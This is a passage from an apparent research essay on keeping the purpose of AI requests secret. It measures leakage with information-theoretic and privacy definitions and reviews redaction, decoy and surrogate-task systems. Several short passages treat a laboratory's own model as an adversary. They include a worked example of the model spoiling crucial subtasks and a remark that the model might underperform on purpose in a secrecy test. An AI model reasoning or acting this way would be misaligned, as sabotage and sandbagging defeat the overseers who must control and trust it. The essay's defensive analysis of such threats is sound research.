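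Alternatively, each solver could run the model's own arithmetic on the disguised numbers, with polynomials replacing the exponentials and square roots, as in THEMIS. Each solver's work would be feasible, but every layer of multiplications can double the degree of the polynomial, and the client needs one more solver than the degree. After 100 layers, it could need about 2^100 solvers. Multiparty computation avoids this growth by having the parties exchange messages at every layer. In either version, the solvers only host the computation, doing arithmetic on random numbers without reading a note.

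### Is a disguise for language impossible?

The theorems do not settle whether summarizing a text can be done in disguise, because they concern exactly defined functions, and "a good summary" is not one. Defining a good summary as the output of a particular model makes the function exact, but then the NP barrier does not apply, because a computer can run the model in a reasonable amount of time. A client with enough hardware could run the model itself and would not need a solver. A disguise would be worth having if it took the client much less computation than running the model, but none of these theorems shows whether that is possible.

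There is still good reason to doubt that summarising is random self-reducible in the way that discrete logarithms are. If it were, a worker that handled most ordinary notes well could help the client summarise every note, however obscure or badly written, and the hardest note would take only a little more work than an average one. That is natural for nonzero numbers modulo 23, since multiplication can turn any one of them into any other, but texts vary enormously in how hard they are to understand. The client would probably have to do the extra work for a hard note when translating the answer back, a step that was supposed to be easy. This is a plausibility argument, and a surprising discovery about language could overturn it.

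InstaHide imitated a perfect disguise but lacked the algebra that makes one secure, and attackers recovered the images. A client can also accept a disguise that reveals some stated part of the input. Feigenbaum and Fortnow point out that their definitions extend to schemes that leak a chosen function of the input, not just its length. The Facebook puzzle is NP-hard, but it has a simple scheme of this kind. The client replaces all the users' names with random numbers, the solver finds 300 numbers that are all connected to each other, and the client looks up the names. The solver sees the whole pattern of friendships but not who anyone is. If it has another copy of the network, it may be able to match the two and identify the users.

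## How can partial secrecy about a purpose be defined and measured?

Most requests partly reveal their purpose. Seeing a request makes some purposes more likely and others less likely, and a measure of leakage expresses that shift as a number. There are several such measures, and which of two requests is safer can depend on the measure used.

### One request and four purposes

Suppose a client asks an AI worker about pensions. The client may be planning a takeover, auditing accounts, writing a news story or doing coursework, and the worker considers these four purposes equally likely. Bidders and auditors always write "summarise these pension liabilities". Journalists and students write that half the time and "explain what a pension liability is" the other half.

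| Purpose | Probability beforehand | Sends the summary request | Probability after a summary request | Probability after an explanation request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 25% | Always | 33.3% | 0% |
| Audit | 25% | Always | 33.3% | 0% |
| News | 25% | Half the time | 16.7% | 50% |
| Coursework | 25% | Half the time | 16.7% | 50% |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. Three quarters of all requests ask for a summary, and bidders send a quarter of all requests, so a third of the summary requests come from bidders.

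Data-protection law uses the word "purpose" differently. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) explains that purpose limitation means disclosing no more data than a stated purpose requires, and that some databases grant access according to that purpose. A client of such a database has to declare its purpose, which the takeover firm wants to avoid.

### Bits and guesses

Mutual information is the oldest of the measures. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the purpose X when an observer sees the request Y:

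I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

With four equally likely purposes, the uncertainty H(X) is 2 bits. It falls to 1.918 bits after a summary request and to 1 bit after an explanation request. The average is 0.75 × 1.918 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.689 bits, so the request leaks 0.311 bits.

This number doesn't measure how often an observer will guess the purpose correctly. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, shows how misleading it can be by comparing two programs that handle a random 80-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise reveals only that they are not all zero. The second always reveals the last 11 bits. The first program leaks less by mutual information, about 10.2 bits compared with 11. But an observer of the first program learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer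 of the second has one chance in 2^69 of guessing it.

Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. Before the request, the best guess is right with probability V(X) = max P(x). Afterwards, the observer picks the likeliest purpose for each request, which gives an average success rate of

V(X | Y) = Σ P(y) × max P(x | y)

Min-entropy leakage is log₂ of the ratio V(X | Y) / V(X). In the example, an observer could guess "takeover" after a summary request and "news" after an explanation request. The success rate is then 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.375, up from 0.25. The ratio is 1.5, so the leakage is log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 bits.

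Min-entropy leakage and mutual information both depend on what the observer believed beforehand. If 1% of clients are takeover bidders, 9% auditors, 30% journalists and 60% students doing coursework, the observer's best guess is "coursework" whichever request arrives, and it is right 60% of the time with or without the request. Min-entropy leakage is therefore zero, even though a summary request raises the probability of a takeover from 1% to 1.8%. Mutual information is small but not zero, at 0.093 bits.

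### What an observer can do with the knowledge

A stock trader doesn't need a takeover to be the likeliest explanation before acting on it. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage to cover such cases. A gain function g(w, x) states how much the observer gains from action w if the secret is x. The observer chooses the action with the highest expected gain:

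V_g(X) = max over w of Σ P(x) g(w, x)

After a request, the observer does the same with the updated probabilities, and averaging over requests gives V_g(X | Y). Comparing the two values gives the g-leakage. If the only actions are guesses, with a gain of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

Suppose the trader can buy shares in the pension fund's company, making £3 million if there is a bid and losing £1 million if there isn't. With four equally likely purposes, buying has an expected gain of zero. After a summary request, the expected gain is £3 million × 1/3 − £1 million × 2/3, or about £333,000. After an explanation request, the trader does nothing. Since a summary request has a probability of 3/4, seeing the request is worth £250,000 on average.

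The ratio used so far would require dividing by zero here. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) studies the difference between the two values instead, partly because a difference can represent an amount of money. The choice also matters for secrets that are very hard to guess. If the chance of a correct guess rises from 2^−1000 to 2^−700, the ratio is 2^300, but the difference is tiny and the secret is still safe from guessing.

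For a laboratory that distrusts its own model, g-leakage is probably the most informative measure. Suppose again that one subtask in 10,000 is crucial. The model gains 100 points by spoiling it, but loses 1 point for each subtask it spoils, because of the added risk of getting caught. Without further information, spoiling a subtask has an expected value of 100/10,000 − 1 = −0.99 points. Now suppose that the crucial subtask contains a phrase that only 49 routine ones share. The model can spoil all 50 subtasks that contain it, gaining 100 points and losing 50.

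Min-entropy leakage is zero here too, because "routine" remains the best guess for every subtask. A test that only asked the model to name each subtask's purpose could therefore miss a leak that makes sabotage worthwhile.

### Bounds that do not depend on the observer's beliefs

The takeover firm doesn't know what an observer believes or wants. Maximal leakage allows for this. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define it as the largest factor by which the request can improve the guessing of any secret connected with the purpose, expressed as a logarithm. This looks hard to calculate, since there are infinitely many such secrets, but they prove that it has a simple formula:

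L(X → Y) = log₂ Σ max P(y | x)

The sum is over requests, and the maximum is over all purposes with nonzero probability. A bidder always sends the summary request, and the highest probability of the explanation request under any purpose is 0.5, so the maximal leakage is log₂(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.585 bits. This equals the min-entropy leakage because the four purposes are equally likely. With 1% bidders and 60% students, maximal leakage is still 0.585 bits, but min-entropy leakage falls to zero.

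The guarantee also covers secrets that nobody thought of in advance. For example, the client's deadline may depend on the purpose. If an observer could guess the deadline 10% of the time before seeing the request, they can guess it at most 15% of the time afterward, provided that the request depends on the deadline only through the purpose. The same maximum increase, a factor of 1.5, applies if the observer gets several guesses or needs only an approximate answer.

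But maximal leakage rises only slightly when a small fraction of users reveal their purpose completely. If one bidder in 100 writes "we are a possible buyer" instead of sending the usual summary request, the leakage rises from 0.585 to 0.595 bits.

Differential privacy is stricter. It normally protects people in a database, by making the published results almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is included. Applied to purposes, it requires that for every request y and every two purposes x and x′,

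P(y | x) ≤ e^ε × P(y | x′)

The number ε limits how far a request can shift the observer's odds between any two purposes. If ε is 0.1, the odds change by about 10% at most. The takeover example exceeds this limit for every finite ε. A student sends the explanation request half the time and a bidder never does, so an observer who sees that request can rule out a takeover.

The firm could fix this by having bidders and auditors send the explanation request 10% of the time. The largest ratio between two purposes would then be 0.5/0.1 = 5, which gives ε = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Maximal leakage would fall slightly, to log₂ 1.4 = 0.485 bits. But a bidder who sends the explanation request gets an answer it has no use for and has to ask again.

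### Choosing which purposes to confuse

The explanation request violates differential privacy because it proves that its sender is *not* a bidder, even though this does the takeover firm no harm. Pufferfish privacy lets a client specify what it wants to hide and from whom. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) lists its three ingredients: a set of secrets, the pairs of secrets that an observer should not be able to distinguish, and a set of beliefs that observers may hold. The same inequality as before must hold, but only for the chosen pairs, under each chosen belief. According to *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022), differential privacy is the special case that makes no assumptions about beliefs and protects every pair of databases that differ in one record.

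If the firm only needs to pass for an auditor, it already does so in the original example. Bidders and auditors behave identically there, so ε is zero for that pair. An observer who sees a summary request can still conclude that the client is probably a bidder or an auditor.

If the firm wants to hide whether there is a takeover at all, how much an observer learns depends on what they believe about the other clients. In the repaired version, bidders send the explanation request 10% of the time. An observer who thinks that all other clients are auditors learns nothing, because auditors do the same. For an observer who thinks they are all students, ε is 1.61, and for one who thinks the other three purposes are equally likely, it is 1.30. The firm has to decide which beliefs to plan for, and the guarantee doesn't cover observers with other beliefs.

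### Observers of limited ability

All these measures assume an observer who draws every possible conclusion from a request, so they overstate some leaks. For example, they count the information in an encrypted note as leaked, even though no efficient observer can use it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adjust mutual information for the observer's ability. They describe an observer by the set V of prediction rules it can apply. Each rule takes a request, or no request, and assigns a probability to every purpose. The remaining uncertainty is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the true purpose, under the best rule in V. Usable information is the amount by which seeing the request lowers it:

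I_V(request → purpose) = H_V(purpose) − H_V(purpose | request)

For an observer who can apply any rule, the usable information equals the mutual information, 0.311 bits. For an observer who cannot tell the two requests apart because they cannot read the language, it is zero. Processing a text can increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. Decrypting a message does this, and explaining a request's jargon to a weaker model might too.

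The same approach gives a value for a single case, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls pointwise information. When a bidder sends a summary request, the observer's probability for the true purpose rises from 25% to 33.3%, so the value is log₂(0.333/0.25) = 0.415 bits. When a student sends it, the value is −0.585 bits, because the request misleads the observer. The average of 0.311 bits understates how much bidders reveal.

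In practice, nobody knows the exact probability that a given purpose leads to a given wording, so we have to estimate the leakage from samples. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of such estimates for usable information. Suppose there are 10,000 requests with known purposes, and the prediction rules never give any purpose a probability below 1%. At 90% confidence, the bound allows a sampling error of up to 0.33 bits, which is more than the leak in the example. This is the worst case, and the real error would probably be smaller.

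Maximal leakage is even harder to estimate. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible requests, and also as the rarest purpose becomes rarer. Estimating it is therefore feasible with two standard requests but not practical for free text.

### How leaks add up

Suppose each client sends several requests, choosing independently each time, and one observer sees them all. A single explanation request lets the observer rule out bidders and auditors. If a client sends only summary requests, each additional one makes it less likely that the client is a journalist or a student.

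| Requests | Best guess is right | Maximal leakage | Sum of separate maximal leakages | Mutual information | Sum of separate mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.585 bits | 0.585 bits | 0.311 bits | 0.311 bits |
| 2 | 43.8% | 0.807 bits | 1.170 bits | 0.549 bits | 0.623 bits |
| 3 | 46.9% | 0.907 bits | 1.755 bits | 0.717 bits | 0.934 bits |
| 5 | 49.2% | 0.977 bits | 2.925 bits | 0.899 bits | 1.556 bits |
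| 10 | almost 50% | 0.999 bits | 5.850 bits | 0.994 bits | 3.113 bits |

For both mutual information and maximal leakage, the total leakage from several requests is at most the sum of their separate leakages if the requests are independent once the purpose is fixed. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* (Wu, Issa and colleagues, 2020) calls this rule weak because the sum keeps growing while the actual leakage levels off. The paper proves that the gap between the leakage and its limit shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the two purposes that are hardest to tell apart. In this example, each extra request halves the distance between the observer's success rate and 50%.

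The limit is 50% because the observer can never tell bidders from auditors, or journalists from students. Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini (2014) prove the general result in *Asymptotic information leakage under one-try attacks*. After enough observations, the observer knows which group of indistinguishable secrets contains the true one and guesses the most likely member of that group. The chance of guessing correctly is the sum of the probabilities of each group's most likely member, which here is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

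Behaving almost alike gives much weaker protection than behaving exactly alike. If auditors sent the explanation request 1% of the time, seeing one request from a client would barely help to distinguish an auditor from a bidder. But over 300 requests, an auditor would have a 95% chance of sending it at least once, so a client who never sent it would look very much like a bidder. Adding random variation has a similar weakness. Boreale and Paolini point out that an adversary who can repeat a randomised query may remove enough of the noise to learn about the secret.

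Min-entropy leakage doesn't obey the sum rule. With 1% bidders, 9% auditors, 30% journalists and 60% students, one or two requests leak nothing by this measure. After three, "audit" becomes the best guess for a client who has sent only summary requests. The observer's overall success rate rises from 60% to 61.5%, so the three requests together leak 0.036 bits, although each alone leaks none. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, derive bounds on the g-leakage of a whole system from that of its parts, but these bounds are more complicated than a sum.

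Questions that leak equally when asked once can also leak very different amounts when repeated. Smith compares checking a password with a binary search. Suppose an observer wants to know which of 16 companies is the target. "Is it company 7?" and "Is it one of the first eight?" each double the chance of a correct guess, from 1/16 to 2/16, so both leak one bit of min-entropy. But four questions of the first kind raise the chance to only 5/16, while four well-chosen questions of the second kind raise it to 100%.

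The sum rules fail completely if the requests are connected by something other than the purpose. Suppose a bidder tosses a coin to choose between two possible targets, then sends one worker that company's pension note and another worker its loan agreements. A researcher comparing the industry also tosses a coin, but sends one company's pension note and the other's loan agreements. Whoever the client is, each worker sees each company half the time, so neither request alone leaks anything about the purpose. The two together reveal it with certainty, because the companies match only if the client is the bidder. The requests unintentionally work like shares of a secret number.

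Differential privacy can avoid this trap if the client counts the company as part of the secret. The ε values of separate requests add up to a valid bound for all of them, but any request that names the company violates the guarantee. Even when no request names the company, the total can grow quickly. With an ε of 1.61 per request, ten requests allow the odds between two purposes to shift by a factor of 5^10, or nearly ten million.

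Pufferfish does not, in general, guarantee that a secret stays protected when a method is used repeatedly. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) constructs a method that has a finite ε for one use but reveals the secret after three uses on average. The paper finds that preventing this requires restrictions much like the ones in differential privacy that Pufferfish was meant to relax.

| Measure | Leakage from one request | Assumption about the observer's prior beliefs | Several requests |
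|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.311 bits | One known set of probabilities | At most the sum, if independent given the purpose |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.585 bits | One known set of probabilities | Can exceed the sum |
| g-leakage | Depends on the gains | One known set of probabilities | Can exceed the sum |
| Maximal leakage | 0.585 bits | Only which purposes are possible | At most the sum, if independent given the purpose |
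| Differential privacy | No finite ε | None | ε values add up, if independent given the secret |
| Pufferfish | ε = 0 for takeover against audit | A chosen set of beliefs | A finite ε may give no lasting protection |
| Usable information | 0 to 0.311 bits | One known set of probabilities, and a stated ability | No general rule |

Current software does little to limit this kind of accumulation. Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that the privacy risks of AI agents with the weakest protections are inferences from combined data and inferences from successive sessions. Of the mechanisms they survey, only information-flow control, which labels data and tracks the labels as the data moves, covers both.

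### Testing secrecy with a guessing game

Since nobody can list the probability of every possible wording, researchers can let a strong model try to guess the purpose instead:

1. A referee draws a purpose at random from a list.
2. The client's software writes the requests it would send for that purpose.
3. The model sees the requests and the list, and names a purpose.

The referee compares the player's success rate over many rounds with the rate expected from blind guessing. In the takeover example, a perfect player would be right 37.5% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, the measured rate would usually be within three percentage points of that.

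A score above chance proves that information leaks. If the model guesses correctly 37.5% of the time among four equally likely purposes, min-entropy leakage is at least 0.585 bits. Fano's inequality also gives a lower bound on mutual information, but here that bound is only 0.055 bits, while the true value is 0.311 bits.

A poor score proves much less, because a cleverer player, or one that had seen more examples, might do better. A player that always answered "takeover" would be right 25% of the time, the same as blind guessing, even though the requests do leak. If the player is the model the laboratory distrusts, it might also guess badly on purpose to convince the laboratory that its secrets are safe. The laboratory would do better to use another model that is at least as capable.

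The score also depends on which alternatives are on the list. If the alternatives to "takeover" are a wedding speech, a recipe and a holiday plan, any mention of pensions is enough to identify the takeover. If they are a merger, a joint venture and a purchase of a minority stake, even an expert may do little better than chance, but knowing that the purpose is one of these four would already be valuable to a trader. Letting the model answer freely avoids the need for a list, but someone then has to decide whether "checking a company before investing in it" counts as a correct guess.

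Mao and Zhao (2026), in *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons*, combine a formal measure with attacks of this sort. They replace the subject matter of a text but keep its sentence structure, so a thief robbing a bank might become a waiter wiping a table. They use mutual information to analyse when this should give a better balance of privacy and usefulness, assuming that meaning and structure are independent in any text. This is a strong assumption, since a contract, for instance, is often recognisable from its sentence structure alone. They then test the disguise by measuring how often attackers reconstruct the original.

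A test result also becomes less reliable over time, because the provider may store the requests and a later model may find clues that the test model missed. How much this matters depends on how long the secret has to last. The takeover firm needs secrecy only until it announces its bid, while a laboratory may need it for longer because it may reuse the same safety methods on several generations of models. The risk from later models disappears only if the request is independent of its purpose.

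### Why these are not cryptographic guarantees

When a request is independent of its purpose, every measure here gives zero. Otherwise, each guarantee depends on a condition that encryption doesn't need. Mutual information, min-entropy leakage and g-leakage are correct only for the assumed prior beliefs, and Pufferfish's guarantee holds only for the beliefs on its list. Usable information and guessing games depend on what a particular observer can do. Encryption's semantic security also assumes that the observer's computing power is limited, but if the underlying mathematical problem is hard, it covers every efficient method, including ones nobody has thought of.

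The guarantees of maximal leakage and differential privacy hold against every observer, but they allow a definite loss of secrecy. Issa and colleagues show that a maximal leakage of L bits can raise the chance of guessing any secret by at most 1 − 2^−L, which is 33 percentage points for 0.585 bits. In cryptography the corresponding bound may be 2^−128, rising to about 2^−108 after a million encrypted messages.

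A client can make the cryptographic number smaller by choosing a longer key, but there is no key when the worker reads the request in plain language. The takeover firm can only change what it sends, or hope that more people with innocent purposes send the same thing. If journalists and students always asked for summaries too, the leakage in the example would be zero by every measure, even though the firm's request had not changed.

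## Can a request be redacted, hidden among decoys or retold as another story?

A client that cannot encrypt its request can still change what it sends. Researchers have tried having the client redact details the worker does not need, hide the real request among decoys, or retell the task as a different one and translate the answer back. Retelling resembles instance hiding for discrete logarithms and can hide the most, but it has no comparable proof of privacy, so the evidence comes from experiments in which a model tries to guess what the client has hidden.

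The rewriting must not reveal the secret, so most of these systems do it on the client's own computer. A small language model there reads the original request and sends an altered version to a more capable model in the cloud.

### Leaving out what the worker does not need

In *PAPILLON*, Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement on real user requests to ChatGPT. One user wanted an email applying for a job as a processor in operations at Wipro in Noida, India. The local model sent the cloud model a request for a formal email to "a company" about a job as a processor in its operations department. In the last step, the local model combines the cloud model's reply with the user's original request.

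With an eight-billion-parameter Llama as the local model, the final answer was at least as good as ChatGPT's original answer for 85.5% of requests. On average, 7.5% of the names, places and other identifying details reached the cloud model. Blanking out these details kept all of them from the cloud model but reduced its quality score from 88.2% to 77.2%. The local model scored 81.5% on its own, so consulting the cloud model added only four points.

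The leakage figure counts only identifying details. The text sent to the cloud model still showed that somebody was applying for an operations job, which was the whole purpose of the request.

Redacting by type of information can also remove the wrong things. A peanut allergy is sensitive health information, but a request for hiking snacks should mention it, while a request for a program that renames files should not. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) therefore trained a small model to rewrite requests so that they include a sensitive detail only if the task requires it. During training, a rewrite that let through any unneeded detail got the lowest possible reward. Otherwise, the reward rose with the share of necessary details it kept and fell if the rewrite was too long.

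After training, 8.0% of the model's rewrites of everyday requests still contained an unneeded sensitive detail, compared with 89.6% for Presidio, a Microsoft tool that redacts by type. On exam-style medical questions, an eight-billion-parameter local model answered 60.7% correctly on its own and 66.7% when it sent edited questions to the cloud model for help. The cloud model answered 79.5% correctly when it saw the unedited questions, so the edited questions closed about a third of the gap. The rewriter also invented details, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child who had suddenly turned pale, and 6.6% of its rewrites contained a sensitive detail that was not in the original.

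For the firm planning a takeover, a rewriter like this would usefully delete "we are a possible buyer", but it would keep the request for a summary of the pension note, because that is the task. Redaction can reduce the firm's request to one that an auditor or student might send, but it can't remove anything more.

### What a model can infer from the rest

*PromptPET* (Yang, Figueira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old in Mountain View who mentions a recent diagnosis of depression and asks for a good therapist nearby. Even without the age, the town and the word "depression", the request for a therapist suggests a mental-health problem. In the paper's tests, a model using a standard list of advertising categories could still recover an average of 1.93 labels about the user from each prompt stripped of identifying details.

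In 2023, Staab and colleagues drew attention to how much personal information language models can infer from ordinary text. Mao and Zhao tested whether GPT-4 could infer attributes such as age, gender and location from texts altered by various methods.

| Method | What it does to the text | Correct inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves it unchanged | 71.3% |
| Preempt | Mainly changes numbers | 70.1% |
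| HaS | Replaces sensitive terms | 47.0% |
| GPT-AA | Rewrites it to defeat a model that infers attributes | 42.3% |
| CROSS-MAP | Changes the subject altogether | 8.2% |

Even GPT-AA, which was designed to counter this attack, left GPT-4 with more than half of its original success rate, while changing the subject worked far better.

Huang and colleagues also used a model to check the rewritten requests for subtler leaks. It flagged at least one in 68.4% of the rewrites from their own system and in 70–86% of those from three others. In their system's rewrites, the most common problem was a combination of details that could identify a person even though no single detail did. Some of the flagged details may have been necessary for the task, in which case the rewriter was right to keep them, but the cloud model still received them.

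To hide a fact completely, the client would have to remove everything correlated with it, and the task itself is often the strongest clue.

### Sending the real request among false ones

Decoys avoid the loss of quality because the real request can stay as it is. Suppose the takeover firm asks for summaries of six companies' pension notes and discards five of them. An observer who knows that a bid is coming, but has no other evidence, has a one-in-six chance of guessing the target. The trader would make £3 million on the right company's shares or lose £1 million on another's, so guessing would break even on average with three decoys and lose about £333,000 with five.

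But all six requests concern pension liabilities, so the observer still learns that the client is interested in that subject. Decoys hide only what differs between them and the real request. To hide its purpose, the firm would also need decoys that suggest other purposes, such as a student's essay questions, and they would have to be as detailed and persistent as its real requests.

A client can also mix decoys into a single prompt. The person looking for a therapist might also ask for a physiotherapist and a dietician, and a program on their computer would then delete the unwanted recommendations. Yang and colleagues report that this gave 45.3% more privacy than removing or generalising details, as measured by how well the provider could profile the user. They did not consider a provider that compares prompts over time.

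Such a provider can easily look for the topic that repeats if the client picks new decoys each time. Suppose the client chooses five decoy topics at random from 999, and later asks another question about the real topic with five decoys drawn afresh from the same 999. There is about a 97.5% chance that the real topic is the only one in both sets. The client could reuse the same decoys, but it would then need a plausible follow-up question for each of them.

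An AI agent that browses the web would also have to browse for its decoy prompts. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) studies an eavesdropper who cannot read an agent's search queries or the pages it visits, but tries to reconstruct the user's prompt from the agent's traffic pattern. A decoy prompt that led to no browsing would not confuse this eavesdropper.

### Turning hospitals into data centres

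*Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PriCon, a system that keeps the real request on the client's computer. The local model instead sends a surrogate task, a different task whose solution it can translate back. The paper distinguishes a task's context, its real-world setting, from its operation, the calculation or decision the user wants.

Their main example is a health authority that has to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Even without names and numbers, this context could reveal an epidemic. To hide the context alone, the local model rewrites the task twice:

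1. It states the problem in neutral terms. Hospitals become "demand groups" and medical supplies become "resource types", but the priorities, limits and requirements stay in place.
2. It gives the neutral problem a new story, in which AI training jobs compete for graphics processors in a data centre.

The surrogate contains placeholders instead of the real figures. The cloud model returns a general procedure or a program for allocating processors. The local model keeps a list of what stands for what, so it can run the procedure on the hospitals' figures.

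A reader can still tell that this surrogate is about sharing out a limited stock. To hide the operation too, PriCon changes the mathematics before it generates the story. Suppose there are 10 units of a supply, and three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units. Their priorities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the harm from a shortage at each hospital is its priority times the square of the number of units it is missing.

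The local model can represent this as a route-finding problem. Each point on the map represents how many hospitals have had their turn and how many units they have received in total. A road from one point to the next represents giving some number of units to the next hospital, and the road's length is the resulting harm. Every route across the map is a way of dividing the supplies, and the shortest route is the division that causes the least total harm.

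| Road | Meaning | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 6 units used | The first hospital gets 6 and lacks 2 | 0.5 × 2² = 2.0 |
| From 6 to 8 units used | The second hospital gets 2 and lacks 3 | 0.3 × 3² = 2.7 |
| From 8 to 10 units used | The third hospital gets 2 and lacks 5 | 0.2 × 5² = 5.0 |

This route has a length of 9.7, and no other is shorter. PriCon then retells the problem as finding the cheapest way to send data through a communication network. The cloud model returns a method for finding the cheapest route, and the local model applies it to its own map to get the answer of 6, 2 and 2 units.

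Before sending a surrogate, the local model checks whether it contains real values, whether its wording or structure reveals the task, and whether the answer can be translated back. If the local model later gets stuck, it requests help using the false story. It also saves successful disguises for similar tasks.

### Guessing what 100 tasks were about

Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks of ten kinds, including logic puzzles, checking alibis, allocating budgets and writing Python programs. They used three small models in turn as the local model and the larger DeepSeek-V4 Pro as the cloud model. After each consultation, they had the cloud model guess the task's context, its operation and both together from everything it had received.

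The table shows how often its first guess was right and how many tokens, in millions, each method used per task. The ranges cover the three local models. The decoy method came from PrivShield, an earlier system for smart homes.

| Method | Context | Operation | Both | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 94–98% | 95–99% | 95–98% | 0.49–0.65 |
| Sensitive values removed | 93–96% | 95–99% | 93–96% | 0.34–0.39 |
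| 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 6–7% | 2.48–2.86 |
| 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 3–4% | 11.4–12.7 |
| PriCon, context hidden | 0% | 31–59% | 0% | 1.96–2.03 |
| PriCon, context and operation hidden | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.31–2.52 |

Removing sensitive values made almost no difference to the guesses, which confirms that redaction does little to hide a purpose. PriCon's full disguise used roughly four to five times as many tokens as asking openly, but about a fifth as many as sending 20 decoys. It averaged about seven rounds of consultation. Reusing a stored disguise from a similar task cut the rounds by up to about 80%.

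When PriCon hid the context, the operation often stayed visible, as the design intended. Disguising the operation while keeping the original context was harder. The cloud model still guessed the operation 2–3% of the time, since hospitals and scarce supplies suggest an allocation problem whatever the mathematics looks like. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend changing the context whenever the operation is secret.

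Most of the protection came from the mathematics. Even without the new story, the neutral version of a task reduced correct guesses of the context to 1–3%, and the route-finding version reduced correct guesses of the operation to 1–2%.

The summary figures for guessing both parts with decoys are probably too low. The paper's breakdown by kind of task gives higher averages, 19–21% with five decoys and 10–15% with 20. Each kind had the same number of tasks, so the summary figures should match these averages. PriCon would still do better than the decoys.

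### Did the guesser know about the disguise?

A guesser that takes the data-centre story at face value will answer "allocating processors in a data centre" every time and score 0%, even if the request contains clues that a more suspicious guesser could use. Wang and colleagues do not report telling the cloud model that the requests might be disguised.

The results with decoys suggest that the cloud model did not know this, or at least did not use it. With five decoys, the model saw six candidate requests. It could nearly always recognise the context of an undisguised request, so picking one of the six at random should have given the right context about 16% of the time, and naming five of the six contexts should have included it about 80% of the time. The actual rates were 9–10% for the first guess and 32–38% for five.

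A guesser that knew about PriCon would ignore the data centre and look for other problems with the same structure. If it also had a list of the benchmark's ten kinds of task, it would name the right kind one time in ten by guessing at random, without reading the request. PriCon picks a story far from the original, so the guesser can also rule out tasks close to the story.

Some secrecy would remain, because many different problems can be turned into finding the shortest route through a network. How much remains depends on which of these problems clients have and how each one shapes the network. If people used PriCon mainly to divide supplies, a strange request about layered communication networks would be a fairly good sign that the client was dividing supplies.

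A laboratory that distrusts its own model should assume that the model's training data covered such methods, possibly including PriCon. The experiment would be more informative if the guesser were given a description of the method, examples of original tasks with their disguises, and many requests from the same client.

### Did the disguise reduce the quality of the answers?

Every method in the table, including sending the original request, solved 100% of the subtasks with every local model. The subtasks were too easy for the cloud model, so the benchmark could not show any loss of quality from disguising the request. PriCon may well make answers worse on harder tasks.

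It is also unclear how much the cloud model contributed. In one example, the original task is a logic puzzle about five people with different floors, pets and occupations. PriCon rewrites it as a meal-planning task on a board of cards, where each card is a cooking stage and arrows show the allowed next steps. According to the request, the board already leaves out all forbidden steps.

In the original puzzle, the forbidden steps are the assignments that violate a clue. The local side has to work out which partial solutions the clues allow before it can use the reply, and the cloud model only explains a textbook method for tracing a path through them. In the hospital example, too, the local side contributes most of the ingenuity by seeing that dividing supplies is like finding a route.

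Wang and colleagues checked that all three small models failed every task on their own. But the failures they counted included timeouts, overlong inputs and program crashes, as well as faulty reasoning. They did not test a small model with the same reformulation and the same number of attempts but without the cloud model. That test would show whether the client needed to consult the cloud model at all.

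An expert can write the rules for PriCon's tasks without seeing the data, as was true of the Boston pay statistics. PriCon uses a cloud model as the expert and also hides the purpose of the rules from it.

### Replacing the subject from a codebook

Mao and Zhao's system, CROSS-MAP, keeps the structure of a text and replaces its subject. For each text, a local model picks a new subject, writes a codebook of matching terms and produces the altered version. The cloud model answers a question about that version, and a second local model uses the codebook to translate the answer back.

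One example comes from a company's report on government audits. CROSS-MAP replaces "government" with "the hospital network" and "lower oil prices" with "reduced insurance reimbursements". It mistakenly also replaces "the Group", the company's name for itself, with "the hospital network". As a result, in the translation, the government rather than the company remains committed to compliance.

Mao and Zhao prove a theorem about when replacing the subject is better than paraphrasing. They score a method by how much information the altered text gives about the original, minus a weight times how much it gives about the answer. A lower score is better. If meaning and structure are independent and both methods preserve the structure equally well, replacing the subject wins when

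r × a > β × λ × b

Here r is the share of the text's information that lies in its meaning instead of its structure, and λ is the same share for the information relevant to the answer. Compared with paraphrasing, replacement removes an extra fraction a of the original meaning and an extra fraction b of the meaning relevant to the answer. The weight on usefulness is β.

If r is 0.8, a and b are both 0.6 and β is 2, replacement scores higher when λ is below 0.4. This fits the intuition that changing the subject matter works for tasks that depend mainly on structure. But nobody knows how to measure these quantities for a real letter or contract, and a higher score does not guarantee that an attacker will fail.

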